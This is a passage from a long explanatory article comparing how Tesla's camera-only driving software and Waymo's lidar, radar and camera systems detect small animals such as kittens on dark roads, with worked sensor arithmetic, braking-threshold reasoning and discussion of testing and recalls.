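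### Too few kittens to learn from

Training adjusts a neural network to reduce its average error over all its labelled examples. Cars and lane markings are very common in those examples, while small animals on dark roads are rare. If one labelled object in 10,000 is a cat at night, a network that misses every one of them loses only 0.01% of its overall accuracy, so training does little to correct the fault. Engineers can give rare examples more weight, collect more of them or generate artificial ones, but repeating a few hundred images of kittens does not cover every posture, coat and street.

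Small size makes this harder. Many detectors shrink the image in stages, and at the first stage where they detect objects, one cell often covers 8 by 8 pixels. The kitten at 28 metres occupies about one cell by two. At the next stage, where cells cover 16 by 16 pixels, it barely fills one. Tesla has not published the details of its network, which may keep finer detail.

The training labels for night footage can be wrong. If neither a person nor a program can detect the kitten in a frame, the label for that patch will be "road", and the network learns to ignore the faint smudges it most needs to detect. One remedy is to track the animal backwards from a later frame, where the car was closer and the kitten clear, and correct the earlier labels.

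Research on animals and self-driving vehicles has also concentrated on large animals. *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (2025), which combines a literature review with a study of online videos and other accounts, found only three publications, 9% of the total, on small or unusual species such as hedgehogs. It also describes Volvo's animal detection system, which is for large animals. Two videos show Teslas using FSD (Supervised) at night hitting stationary deer that the system had not detected. On other occasions, the car's display showed a deer as a small bird, a large cat or a pedestrian. A deer covers many times more pixels than a kitten, so poor resolution probably doesn't explain those errors.

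A video from August 2026 supports the same conclusion. InsideEVs described an owner's Tesla driving towards a fallen tree at night without slowing down, until the driver braked. The owner went back three more times, with the same result. This is one owner's account, and the article concerns software for the older Hardware 3, which has much less computing power than the later system. Still, random noise would not hide a whole tree four times in a row, while a network trained on few fallen trees could well miss the same one every time.

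### Missed animals and false braking

Lowering the detection threshold causes more false braking, which drivers call phantom braking. The UK manual warns that Tesla's cruise control may slow for objects "that either do not exist" or are outside the car's lane. CarsGuide reported that owners in Australia complained of phantom braking in tunnels, and that Tesla replied that tunnels were a known limitation.

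The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Let $p$ be the probability that a faint patch is an animal, $M$ the harm of hitting it and $B$ the harm of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when $pM$ is greater than $(1-p)B$, or

$$p > \frac{B}{M+B}.$$

If hitting a kitten is 20 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of a kitten is above about 5%. If the patch could be a crawling child, $M$ is vastly larger and the car should brake even if the probability is tiny. The software therefore has to estimate both whether anything is there and what it might be. Someone at Tesla also has to decide, at least implicitly, how much a cat's life counts against a passenger's comfort and the risk of a car behind running into the taxi.

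Animals are rare, which makes the choice harder. Suppose a car meets a cat in its lane once every 1,000 miles of night driving, and its software raises a false alarm once every 10 miles. That makes 100 false alarms for each real cat. Over the roughly 100,000 miles that the Austin fleet may have driven after dark in a week of October, the cars would stop needlessly 10,000 times to save at most 100 cats, and passengers would not put up with that for long.

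The car can also slow down without stopping. Easing off from 35 to 25 miles per hour delays the passenger by a few seconds and carries little risk of a rear-end crash, so $B$ is small and the car can do it on much weaker evidence than a full stop requires. Slowing also improves the evidence, since the software gets more frames and a closer view before it must decide whether to stop.

### Experiments in the dark

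One way to help an ordinary camera is to brighten its image before a detector analyses it. *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor* (2026) uses an image generator to relight dark pictures, then runs YOLO26s, a small, fast detector, on the result. The paper reports better detection on ExDark, a set of 7,363 real photographs taken in poor light. They show 12 kinds of object, including cats and dogs, but the set was not made for driving.

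One of its measures counts a detection as correct only if the predicted box and the true box overlap by at least half of their combined area. This test is strict for small objects. If a kitten is 9 pixels high in the image, a box just over 3 pixels too high or too low fails, although a car would brake just as well with the box slightly out of place.

The experiment also covers driving, with computer-generated street scenes and a detector fine-tuned only on clear daytime images from a simulator. This setup isolates the benefit of relighting, because the fine-tuning included no night driving, but it also makes relighting look more useful than it would be to Tesla, which can train on night video from its own cars. Relighting cannot recover detail that the camera never captured, so an image generator fills in what is likely, and on a dark road empty tarmac is much more likely than a kitten.

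Day and night driving images are difficult to compare because traffic and weather change between drives. *DarkDriving* (2026) provides what it describes as the first real-world driving dataset with matched day and night images for such comparisons. Researchers can use it to compare a brightened night image with a daytime image of the same place, and to test whether brightening also improves 2D and 3D object detection. *DarkDriving* reports that the benefits carry over to nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset.

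No published experiment seems to have measured how far away a car's camera can detect a small grey animal on tarmac at night. Comparing that distance with the car's stopping distance would test Musk's explanation much more directly than a general score for night images would.

Other researchers have turned to thermal cameras, which record an animal's heat and so do not depend on headlights or fur colour. *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles via Thermal Sensing* (2025) justifies the switch by stating that visible-light systems fail in darkness. This is too sweeping, since such cameras detect many things under street lamps. *Synthetic Thermal Image Generation for Real-Time Animal Detection Under Low-Visibility Conditions* (2026) deals with artificial thermal images for the same kind of task.

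The deer study also shows why large animals get most of the attention. Americans filed more than 1.8 million insurance claims for collisions with animals in the year to June 2024, and deer accounted for about 72% of them. A kitten rarely damages a car enough for anyone to file a claim, so these figures leave out most collisions like the one Musk described. A thermal camera may also have trouble distinguishing a cat from the road. After a summer day in Austin, tarmac can stay warm for hours, and its surface may be close to the temperature of a cat's fur when the evening's rides begin.

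## Tesla's proposed remedy: unprocessed camera data and a larger neural network

Tesla's remedy is to keep the cameras and change the software. The neural network works from the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed image, an approach Musk calls photon counting. Raw readings can preserve faint light that processing would discard. The network in v15, the latest version of the driving software, is also reportedly ten times larger, which may make it better at recognising what that light shows.

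### What the sensor records

During an exposure, photons that reach a pixel release electrons in the silicon, which the pixel stores as electric charge. The chip converts this charge into a voltage, then into a whole number, the raw reading. On most colour cameras, each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so a raw frame is a mosaic of single-colour readings that is unsuitable for viewing.

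Musk gave a fuller explanation on an earnings call, where he denied that the sun blinds the cameras. Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi’s biggest challenge seems to be this one thing* (2025) quotes him saying that Tesla uses "direct photon count", and that a normal image looks washed out because "the post-processing of the photon counting washes things out".

Tesla's cameras use ordinary image sensors, which add up the charge from a whole exposure, although the phrase suggests special hardware and sensors that register photons one at a time do exist. Even the low-noise industrial camera built around Sony's IMX490 would miscount by at least one electron about a third of the time.

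### What processing does to the dark parts of an image

In most cameras, a circuit called an image signal processor turns the raw readings into a picture for people. It fills in the missing colours at each pixel from neighbouring pixels and smooths noise. It applies a tone curve, which brightens the dark parts relative to the bright ones, then rounds each value to one of 256 levels (8 bits). Many cameras also compress the result to save space.

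Noise reduction is risky on a dark road. It removes small differences between neighbouring pixels because most of them are random. If a kitten is 5% brighter than the road and each pixel varies randomly by 32%, a strong filter can blend the kitten into the road.

Rounding does less harm, provided the tone curve is sensible. Suppose a pixel can record up to 10,000 photons and receives 10 from the dark road. If the processor divided that range into 256 equal levels, each would be about 39 photons wide, and both the road and the kitten would be recorded as black. The standard curve for computer images, sRGB, makes the levels much narrower in the dark, about 3 photons wide at this brightness. Noise then scatters the road's pixels over a few levels and the kitten's over slightly higher ones on average, which preserves most of the difference between them. In this example, rounding lowers the signal-to-noise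 ratio by only about 4%. But some curves turn everything below a certain brightness black to make the picture look cleaner, which would erase the kitten.

*Dark-ISP* (2025), a paper on detecting objects in low light, argues that processed images inherently lose information and compound the noise. It also criticises earlier work that reduced raw readings to fewer bits. From the arithmetic above, the size of the loss seems to depend on the processor and its settings. Photon counting could therefore preserve only a few per cent more information, or it could determine whether the network receives any signal from a kitten at all.

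As an intermediate case, suppose processing halves the signal-to-noise ratio. On the dark street described earlier, the distance at which the software can reliably detect the kitten would fall from 18 metres to less than 13 with headlights alone, and from 11.5 metres to less than 6 under street lamps. Raw readings would only restore the original distances, which already assumed that the camera discarded no data. No software can recover light that never reached the sensor, so at 35 miles per hour the car would still detect the kitten too late to stop.

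### What the network gains

With raw readings, training can set the smoothing and tone curve to suit detection instead of the human eye. The noise in raw readings also follows the square-root rule, which smoothing and tone curves obscure, so the network can learn how much weight to give each one. The network can also combine several frames before processing has clipped or flattened faint detail.

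However, raw readings are not necessarily easier to use. *ILLRAW* (2026), which proposes a detector built for them, notes that raw values cluster in a narrow range, especially in low light. In the example above, the dark road falls in the bottom thousandth of the scale.

*Raw or Cooked?* (2023) found that a detector performed poorly when fed raw images directly. It performed well with each of three simple image adjustments whose settings the network learned in training. Two of these, including a learned version of the usual tone curve, beat a detector trained on ordinary colour images. So the network still needed a tone curve, but did better when its shape was learned in training. The paper also reports an advantage in low light, but only from comparing example pictures by eye.

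*Efficient Visual Computing with Camera RAW Snapshots* (2022) reports the most relevant numbers. Its detection score at night was 3.7 higher with raw data than with 8-bit colour images, and the gain for small objects was 11.2. Researchers commonly call an object small if it covers less than 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in total, and the kitten covered only 170. The paper attributes the gains mainly to detail that 8-bit images lose through clipping and overexposure, which affect bright areas, such as those around headlights and lamps. Its examples also show improvement in the shadows, but its explanation supports Musk's claim about glare more than his claim about the dark.

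Training data is another obstacle. *Towards RAW Object Detection in Diverse Conditions* (2024) reports that there are no large collections of raw images for a network's initial training, so researchers often adapt a network trained on processed images. The paper argues that starting this way limits how well the network can use the extra information in raw data.

Tesla can record raw video with its own cars, but it trained v15's vision encoder, the part of the network that interprets camera images, on millions of internet videos, according to 凤凰网's *【网通社快报】特斯拉在美国市场推出FSD v15，马斯克称实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026). Internet videos have been through an image processor and then heavy compression, so they can teach a network what a cat looks like, but not how it appears at ten photons per pixel. Tesla presumably trains the network further on its own recordings. For detecting small animals at night,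 the amount of raw night footage in those recordings matters more than the number of internet videos.

### What v15 contains

According to 凤凰网, Elluswamy said the larger network has about 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), up from about 1 billion. AI唱反调 reports the same increase from v14 to v15. It adds that the planned improvements come from seven parallel tracks that engineers develop and test separately, and that about 40% of these improvements had reached the fleet by September. It is unclear whether detecting animals at night has its own track.

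More parameters give a network more room to learn rare things, such as a crouching cat half hidden by a kerb, without getting worse at common ones. But the car's computer limits how many times the network can use each parameter per frame. 凤凰网 gives an estimate of 300 to 500 trillion operations per second for the current hardware, or 10 to 17 trillion per frame at 30 frames a second. Each use of a parameter takes about two operations, so a network with 10 billion parameters could use each one at most about 500 to 800 times per frame. That is too few to apply every parameter to each of the roughly 21,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels in a single 5-megapixel image, and the car has eight cameras.

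The car therefore can't run the whole network on every patch. It has to shrink the images, use only part of the network at a time or process fewer frames. Tesla has not said which it does, but shrinking the images would be particularly bad for detecting an animal that covers about one patch.

### The release, and the claim of a 25-fold improvement

The first customers received v15 on 21 November 2026, and Tesla planned a wider release for December (Faisal, 2026, *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*). *Tesla FSD v15 startet* (Schock, 2026), citing the site Not a Tesla App, reports that the first version, 15.0.1, went only to recent Model Ys in the United States and Canada. Cars with the older Hardware 3 will not get v15. 凤凰网 says customers' cars and the Robotaxi fleet run the same software.

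In its announcement, which appears in Chinese in 新浪网's *特斯拉FSD v15开始推送，升级端到端驾驶网络* (2026), Tesla promises better detection of animals, debris, potholes and standing water, and more natural speeds in school zones and bad weather. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* specifically mentions small animals. Neither account mentions any improvement at night. The clearest link between v15 and night driving is still Elluswamy's forecast of overnight service, which had not begun in Austin by early December even though customers had v15.

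Tesla's main safety claim is that the new encoder improves the rate of critical interventions, in which a human has to step in, by a factor of 25. Nedelea notes that Tesla gave neither the starting rate nor the driving conditions. According to Schock, Electrek pointed out that Musk had made similar promises about v12 and v14.

Faisal also cites Electrek's estimate that a 25-fold improvement would mean about 50,000 miles between critical interventions. At that rate, a driver would have needed to step in about nine times during the 438,000 miles the Austin fleet drove in one October week. The true number may be lower, since Robotaxis stay within a limited area that Tesla knows well.

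Interventions could fall 25-fold overall without any improvement in how the cars handle small animals. If animals caused 1% of the old interventions and that number did not change, they would cause a quarter of those that remained. Drivers also intervene only for things they notice, and a tired driver may well miss a grey kitten that the cameras miss, which would make the intervention rate look better.

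Nedelea describes a drive of about 25 minutes in which the video maker Sawyer Merritt found v15 more cautious around pedestrians than v14. It braked for a person running across a car park before Merritt had spotted them. That is encouraging, but a running adult is far easier to detect than a kitten, so early impressions like this do not show whether v15 can detect small animals at night.

### Slower driving, brighter headlights and thermal cameras

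Tesla could make the kitten easier to save without adding lidar or radar. The simplest way is to slow to 20 miles per hour, which would be enough to save it even under dim street lamps. Driving at 20 instead of 35 would add almost four minutes to a three-mile trip, but slowing only for a dark half-mile of residential streets would add less than 40 seconds. The v15 announcement shows that Tesla already adjusts speed for school zones and bad weather, so adjusting it for darkness should be possible.

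Doubling the headlights' output would extend the detection distance by only 19%, from 18 metres to between 21 and 22. Reaching 28 metres, the stopping distance from 35 miles per hour, would take nearly six times the current output, which would dazzle oncoming drivers. Adaptive headlights, which dim only the part of the beam that would shine in other people's eyes, could provide some of that extra light.

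Near-infrared lamps avoid most of the dazzle because their light is barely visible or invisible to people. Silicon sensors can detect this light, but ordinary colour cameras usually have a filter that blocks it, so Tesla might have to change the cameras as well as the lamps. The pigment in dark fur also absorbs less near-infrared than visible light, so a cat that blends into the road in visible light may stand out in near-infrared.

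A thermal camera could give a much stronger signal. One that is 640 pixels wide with a 32-degree view would put about 75 pixels on the kitten at 28 metres. Such cameras can typically distinguish temperatures about 0.05 degrees Celsius apart. If the fur is 2 degrees warmer than the road, the difference is 40 times the noise in a single pixel, compared with about a sixth of the noise in the visible-light example.

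Warm tarmac remains a weakness for thermal cameras, but less so for robotaxis running late at night. While the road is warmer than the cat's fur, the cat appears as a cool patch. When the road cools to about the temperature of the fur, the body has little thermal contrast for a while, though the eyes and the insides of the ears are usually warmer. Later in the night, the cat stands out as a warm patch. The thermal study of deer described earlier supports the general method, but a deer is a much larger target.

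Fitting thermal cameras would be a bigger change for Tesla than any software update. Tesla would have to add them to every car, and they couldn't sit behind the windscreen with the other cameras because ordinary glass blocks the wavelengths they use. Tesla would also need thermal recordings for training, and internet videos can't provide many of them.

### How Tesla could show that the problem is solved

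A test needs enough encounters to rule out luck. Suppose the software misses a share $p$ of the animals it meets, and each encounter is independent of the others. The chance of $n$ encounters without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 encounters and no misses, Tesla could say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, 300 encounters without a miss would happen no more than about one time in 20. To claim a rate below 0.1%, Tesla would need 3,000 encounters without a miss. If there were one miss, the 1% claim would require about 475 encounters instead of 300.

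The encounters must also be varied and include the hard cases. Three hundred encounters with white cats under bright lamps provide little evidence of how well a car detects grey kittens in the dark, and 300 approaches to the same dummy on the same street amount to far fewer than 300 independent trials.

Staged tests give the most control. Tesla could place kitten-sized dummies, with fur that reflects light as a real cat's does, on closed roads at night and measure how far away the car detects each one. Suppose it tested three coats, two kinds of lighting and two positions, with 300 runs for each of the 12 combinations. At five minutes per run, ten cars could finish the 3,600 runs in 30 hours of driving each, or about a week of nights. Detection distance is more informative than a hit or miss, because a car could pass every run while detecting the dummy only two metres before it was too late.

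The test should also include empty roads, because a car could avoid missing any kittens by braking for every shadow. By counting needless stops per mile, testers could tell whether Tesla had solved the problem or only lowered the threshold for braking.

Simulation can cover far more coats, postures and streets than a test track. Its results depend on how accurately it models the camera, and many driving simulators produce clean, processed pictures. A practical compromise is to insert artificial kittens into raw recordings from real night drives, with the correct amount of random noise. The noise is easy to model, but the way fur reflects headlights is harder. Tesla could use the simulator to look for conditions where the software fails, then recreate the worst ones on a track.

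Logged encounters are the most realistic evidence and the easiest to misread. If the cars meet one cat per 1,000 miles of night driving, as in the earlier example, the Austin fleet would have met about 100 a week in October and reached 300 in three weeks. But a log compiled from the software's own detections leaves out the animals it missed, which are the ones Tesla needs to count. A driverless car might even run over a kitten without recording a collision, because the bump would be small and there is no driver to feel it.

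Tesla could fix this by having people review a random sample of night video, since a kitten that was invisible at 28 metres may be obvious at 8. Mounting thermal cameras or lidar on a few test cars would be better, because they would also detect animals that never show up on the ordinary cameras.

Tesla has published little relevant evidence. AI唱反调 relays the company's statement that its unsupervised cars had driven more than 380,000 miles by July without a major accident for which they were responsible. By the same 3/n rule, this shows only that such accidents happen less than about once every 127,000 miles. Tesla did not say how many of those miles were driven in the dark, and killing a kitten would probably not count as a major accident. The company does not appear to have published how many animals its cars encountered or missed, how far away they detect animals at night, or how often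 they brake unnecessarily.

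## Waymo's cars at night: what lidar and radar add

Waymo already offers the overnight service that Tesla has been working towards. Riders can hail its driverless cars "24 hours a day, 7 days a week", according to Waymo's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and Austin is one of its cities. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo took its cars off freeways in November 2026 after several of them drove into closed lanes, but this doesn't restrict their hours. Running all night shows that Waymo accepts the risk of meeting small animals in the dark, but not how many of them the cars detect.

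### Which sensors are on the road

Press coverage of Musk's post usually compared Tesla's cameras with Waymo's sixth-generation system. According to Waymo (2024), that system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views of up to 500 metres by day and night. Most Waymo cars use the older fifth-generation system, fitted to Jaguar I-Paces. It has 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*.

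Potter was wrong to say that a fleet of more than 4,000 had the sixth-generation sensors. In August 2026 only about 300 Ojais, the vans that carry the new system, were in commercial service, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in July, covers 3,871 fifth-generation cars. Rivers reports that Waymo had 4,488 vehicles of both generations by the end of November. If all the older cars were still running, about 600 vehicles, or one in seven, had the newer sensors.

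Both generations combine cameras, lidar and radar, so the kitten poses much the same problem for each. Waymo (2020) describes a fifth-generation lidar that covers every direction to beyond 300 metres, plus four short-range lidars around the sides of the car. The main change in the cameras is a 17-megapixel sensor. Waymo (2026) calls it a generation ahead of other car cameras in low light, but gives no measurement. More pixels don't bring in more light from the kitten, so these cameras are subject to the same random noise as Tesla's.

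### Timing the echo

At 35 miles per hour, the car has to detect the kitten from 28 metres away to stop in time. A laser pulse takes about 187 billionths of a second to travel that far and back. A timing error of one billionth of a second shifts the measured distance by 15 centimetres, half the kitten's length, so a lidar has to time the pulse to within a small fraction of a billionth of a second to record any shape.

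Lidar can detect grey fur on grey tarmac, as long as the fur reflects enough of the pulse to register. Lambert wrote that lidar works the same at midnight as at noon. It may work slightly better at midnight, because sunlight is the main source of stray light in the detector.

The kitten's small size is still a problem for lidar. Waymo doesn't publish the spacing of its laser beams, but 0.1 degrees is a reasonable figure for illustration. At 28 metres the kitten is 0.31 degrees high and 0.61 degrees long, so three rows of six beams hit it, or about 18 points. At 60 metres only about 4 points land on it, because the number falls with the square of the distance. If the beams were 0.2 degrees apart, only 4 or 5 points would land on it even at 28 metres.

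The lidar can scan the kitten many times before the car has to brake. If it scans ten times a second, a car doing 35 miles per hour makes about 20 scans while it travels from 60 metres away to 28, and together these put about 180 points on the kitten. To combine the scans, the software must correct for the car's movement, as it must with camera frames, but the measured distances make that easier.

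### Telling a kitten from a bump in the road

Nearly all the lidar points ahead of the car come from the road, so the software first estimates the road's surface. It can fit a smooth surface to the lowest points and then look for anything above it.

If the lidar sits 2 metres above the ground, neighbouring rows of beams hit flat tarmac about 70 centimetres apart at a distance of 28 metres, so each row should return a distance about 70 centimetres greater than the row below. When a kitten is in the way, three successive rows all return about 28 metres, and no points come from the 2.3 metres of road hidden behind it. The software can use both the upright cluster of points and the gap to detect the animal.

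A small error in the estimated slope of the road can hide the kitten. If the software is wrong by 0.2 degrees, it misjudges the road's height at 28 metres by 10 centimetres, two-thirds of the kitten's height. To avoid braking for such errors, it could ignore everything less than 10 centimetres above the estimated surface, but that would leave only the top row of about six lidar points. A lower threshold would keep more of the points from the kitten, but also more from potholes, leaves and patches of repaired tarmac. A detailed map can help, because a bump that isn't on Waymo's map deserves more attention than a speed hump that is.

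Even a clear cluster of 18 points gives only a position, a size and a rough outline, and a crumpled paper bag can produce almost the same cluster. Waymo says that for objects close to the car, its short-range lidars detect an obstacle precisely and its cameras supply the detail needed to identify it. On a dark street the cameras may not capture that detail, so a lidar can detect an object well before the software can identify it as a cat.

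### What weakens the return

Dark fur absorbs much of the pulse, but at this distance it usually still reflects more than enough light for the lidar to detect. Makers of long-range car lidars often quote the distance at which their product detects a surface that reflects 10% of the light, and 200 metres is a typical figure. The strength of the return is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, so the same surface at 28 metres sends back about 50 times the minimum the lidar can detect. Fur that reflected only 2% would still send back about 10 times the minimum. The small number of beams that hit the kitten limits detection more than the strength of each return does.

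Fog weakens the lidar pulse in both directions. When people can see only about 100 metres, between a tenth and a fifth of the light survives the 56-metre round trip. The surface that reflects 10% of the light would still return at least five times the minimum needed for detection, but fog droplets also reflect light and create false points in the lidar data. Raindrops and spray do the same. Waymo says its latest lidar works better in bad weather and spray, but again gives no figures.

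Dirt on the lidar's window also counts twice. A film that blocks half the light leaves only a quarter of the signal.

The shallow angle of the beams reduces the light returned by the road more than the light returned by the kitten. From 2 metres up, a beam meets the tarmac at about 4 degrees, so the road returns roughly a fourteenth as much light as an upright surface of the same material. The kitten's side faces the lidar almost squarely and returns far more. Wet tarmac acts partly like a mirror and reflects most of the pulse away from the car. The kitten still shows up, but the software has fewer road points to measure its height against.

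### The space next to the car

A roof lidar has a blind area around the vehicle. If it sits 2 metres up and 2 metres behind the front edge of a bonnet 90 centimetres high, it can't detect a kitten less than about 1.4 metres in front of the bumper. The short-range lidars mostly cover this area. Waymo has also patented a system of close-in cameras that works with lidar to classify objects within a few metres, according to an abstract in Justia's *Patents Assigned to Waymo LLC*. The patent doesn't establish that Waymo's cars use the system.

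Changing Lanes' *The Death of KitKat* argues that driverless cars typically can't sense the space directly beside and beneath them, and instead infer what is there from earlier observations. This seems too broad a claim about the space beside a car with lidars at four points around its sides. It is fairer about the space beneath the car, which matters because cats shelter under parked cars. A car waiting for a passenger would need to keep a record that a cat went under it and had not come out. Neither stopping distance nor the time of day matters in that case.

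### Does radar handle it too?

Lambert called a grey pet on a dark road "the exact thing lidar and radar handle". Popa wrote that lidar and radar, unlike cameras, do not need light and contrast. That is correct, but radar does need an echo strong enough to stand out from those of everything else on the street.

Engineers express the strength of an echo as a radar cross-section, an area that depends on an object's material and shape as well as its size. A car's metal panels and corners might give it a cross-section of 10 square metres. A kitten's small, rounded body absorbs much of the radio energy and scatters the rest in all directions. If its body is modelled as a ball 12 centimetres across that reflects 40% of the energy, its cross-section is about 0.005 square metres, one two-thousandth of the car's.

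Radio waves spread out on the way to the object, and the echo spreads out again on the way back. The received power is therefore proportional to

$$P \propto \frac{\sigma}{d^4},$$

where $\sigma$ is the cross-section and $d$ the distance. The fourth power helps the kitten, since an object with one two-thousandth of the cross-section is detectable at about a seventh of the distance. A radar that can just detect the car at 200 metres could just detect the kitten at 30, barely beyond the stopping distance from 35 miles per hour. If the radar's range for a car were 300 metres, its range for the kitten would be 45.

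The table compares the sensors for the same kitten, sitting still on the dark street under street lamps. The first three distances in the table are the stopping distances from 25, 35 and 45 miles per hour. The last column gives the strength of the radar echo as a multiple of the weakest echo that the 200-metre radar can detect.

| Distance | Camera's signal-to-noise ratio | Lidar points per scan | Radar echo |
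|---|---|---|---|
| 16 m | 3.6 | 55 | 12 |
| 28 m | 2.1 | 18 | 1.3 |
| 44 m | 1.3 | 7 | 0.2 |
| 60 m | 1.0 | 4 | 0.06 |

The radar column is optimistic because it assumes an otherwise empty road. A flat piece of metal 3 centimetres square, facing the radar directly, returns more than 100 times as much energy as the kitten. Drain covers, kerbs and drinks cans can all mask the echo from a small animal nearby. An ordinary car radar may be unable to separate objects less than about 3 degrees apart. At 28 metres, that is a strip of road 1.5 metres wide, and everything at the same distance within it merges into one echo.

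Radar can normally use speed to separate an animal's echo from the road's, but a sitting kitten approaches the car at the same speed as the road around it. Older systems often ignored stationary echoes to avoid braking for signs and drain covers. A kitten running diagonally towards the car at 5 metres per second is much easier to distinguish, because it approaches 3.5 metres per second faster than the road does. If it runs straight across the car's path, its approach speed is nearly the same as the road's.

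Both generations of Waymo's system use imaging radar, which has many more antenna channels and so separates directions more finely. At a resolution of 1 degree, the strip at 28 metres narrows to 50 centimetres, so the kitten's echo is mixed with reflections from much less of the street. Waymo says its imaging radar is better than traditional radar at tracking objects that are "moving, barely moving, or stopped", and that it can detect a motorcyclist from hundreds of metres away. This is weak evidence that it can detect a cat, because a motorcycle is large and made mostly of metal.

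Based on these figures, the press was right about lidar at ordinary city speeds but overstated how much radar helps. Radar could help detect a running dog or a deer, especially in fog, but a sitting kitten is close to the worst case for it.

### Combining weak evidence

Sensor fusion combines the readings of several kinds of sensor into one picture of the road. One simple method uses a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a reading is if a kitten is there than if it isn't. If the sensors make their errors independently, the software can multiply the ratios:

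$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \times L_{\text{camera}} \times L_{\text{lidar}} \times L_{\text{radar}}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability of a kitten before the readings and $p$ the probability after them.

For the kitten at 60 metres, suppose that 1% of the doubtful patches on such streets turn out to be animals. The camera's signal-to-noise ratio is only about 1, so a patch that looks brighter than the road by at least one unit of noise is about 3 times as likely with a kitten there as without one. Suppose also that the lidar's four raised points are only 4 times as likely with a kitten there, since litter could also produce them. The radar can't detect the kitten at this distance, so its reading is equally likely either way.

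The camera alone raises the probability from 1% to 3%, and the lidar alone raises it to 4%. Both are below the 5% at which braking was worthwhile in the earlier example, where hitting a kitten was 20 times as bad as a needless stop. Together, the two sensors raise it to 11%. The car would also have two seconds before it needed to brake firmly, so it could ease off and wait for better readings.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the camera's and lidar's errors are independent. This holds well for sensor noise, because random variation in the light a camera records is unrelated to random errors in timing a laser pulse. But a real object on the road, such as a crumpled bag, can produce both the bright patch and the raised points, so that both sensors are wrong for the same reason. In the extreme case, the camera's reading adds nothing to the lidar's, and the probability stays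 at 4%.

Extra sensors also help less when the same problem affects all of them. Suppose the camera misses 30% of kittens, the lidar 5% and the radar 60%. If their errors were independent, all three would miss the same kitten only 0.9% of the time. But if 2% of kittens are hidden behind a parked car until the last moment, no sensor detects those in time, and the combined miss rate rises to about 2.9%. Waymo (2021) describes a similar case involving a person, a worker who steps out from behind a truck late at night. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told a conference that lidar and radar provide "an additional safety net", Fortune (2025) reported. That is true of failures that affect one kind of sensor, such as darkness for a camera, but not of failures that affect every sensor.

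Fusion can also help before any one sensor's data has settled whether an animal is there. Rose's threshold of 5 was so high because the software had to search about 32,000 patches in every frame. If the lidar has already found something at one spot, the software needs to check only that patch in the camera image, which can help confirm a kitten too faint to find by searching the whole frame. With a threshold of 2, noise would cause a false detection in that patch about once in 44 frames, while the kitten at 28 metres would exceed the threshold in just over half of frames.

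Modern systems usually train a neural network on the sensors' readings together instead of multiplying ratios by hand. Waymo mentions such learned models, and says its short-range lidars let the software attach accurate distances to camera images. A trained network doesn't have to assume the sensors' errors are independent, because it can learn which errors tend to occur together. But it needs examples, and cats on dark roads are as rare in Waymo's training data as in anyone else's unless the company deliberately collects more.

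### Detecting a hazard without avoiding it

Two of Waymo's recalls show that good sensors are not enough. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit in April 2026, detected water that it might not be able to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo responded by keeping its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Tesla's closing time in Austin similarly limits when its cars operate.

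The second recall concerns freeway construction zones. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the traffic cones. Waymo told NHTSA that the software had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The sensors were probably not at fault, because a traffic cone is several times as tall as a kitten and often has reflective bands. Waymo updated the software on all its driverless cars by the end of June. Rivers reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

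The same problem could arise with animals. A car might detect a low object in its lane but drive over it, either because its software classified the object as litter or because it rated swerving or braking hard as more dangerous. Lidar makes detection more reliable in the dark, but the designers still have to choose how the car responds to a small object it can't confidently identify.

### What Waymo has disclosed about animals

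Long before Musk's post, when Waymo introduced its fifth-generation sensors, it listed a family pet rushing into the street at night among the situations they had to handle. Smart Cities Dive reported that Deborah Hersman, then Waymo's chief safety officer, wrote that the cars constantly detect animals, pedestrians, cyclists and workers, and predict their movements from "speed, trajectory and road context". Both statements describe what Waymo designed the system to do, without giving a success rate.

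CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxi Stops for Kids Chasing Dogs Chasing Ball into Street* (2025) describes a video that Waymo posted on X. Small dogs, followed by children, run out past parked vehicles in poor visibility, and the car brakes sharply for the first dog. The video is good evidence that the system can react to a small, fast-moving animal, but Waymo chose the clip, and a running dog is easier to detect than a kitten sitting still.

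Waymo could provide much better evidence. It says its cars drive millions of miles a week. If a million of those miles are after dark and a car meets one cat in its lane every 1,000 miles, as in the earlier example, the fleet has about 1,000 such encounters a week. A week without a miss would put the miss rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The cars' lidar would also record many animals that their cameras missed, so Waymo could measure how much lidar adds by running its detection software on the night recordings with and without the lidar data. The company does not appear to have published such a comparison for animals, or the distance at which its cars detect them.

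That distance would also help outsiders judge individual collisions. When a Waymo car killed a pet dog, the company called the collision "unavoidable", according to Popular Science's *Why are 'driverless' cars still hitting things?*. To check that claim, an investigator would need to know when the dog came into view, when the car detected it and how much room the car had left to stop.

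## Musk's arguments against lidar and the replies

Musk began arguing against lidar years before Tesla had a robotaxi. He has said that people drive using only their eyes, that working on lidar distracts engineers from the harder problem of vision, that conflicting sensor readings make a car more dangerous, and that cheap cars will win because there will be more of them. Some of the best evidence about these arguments comes from Tesla's own cars.

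### What Tesla removed, and when

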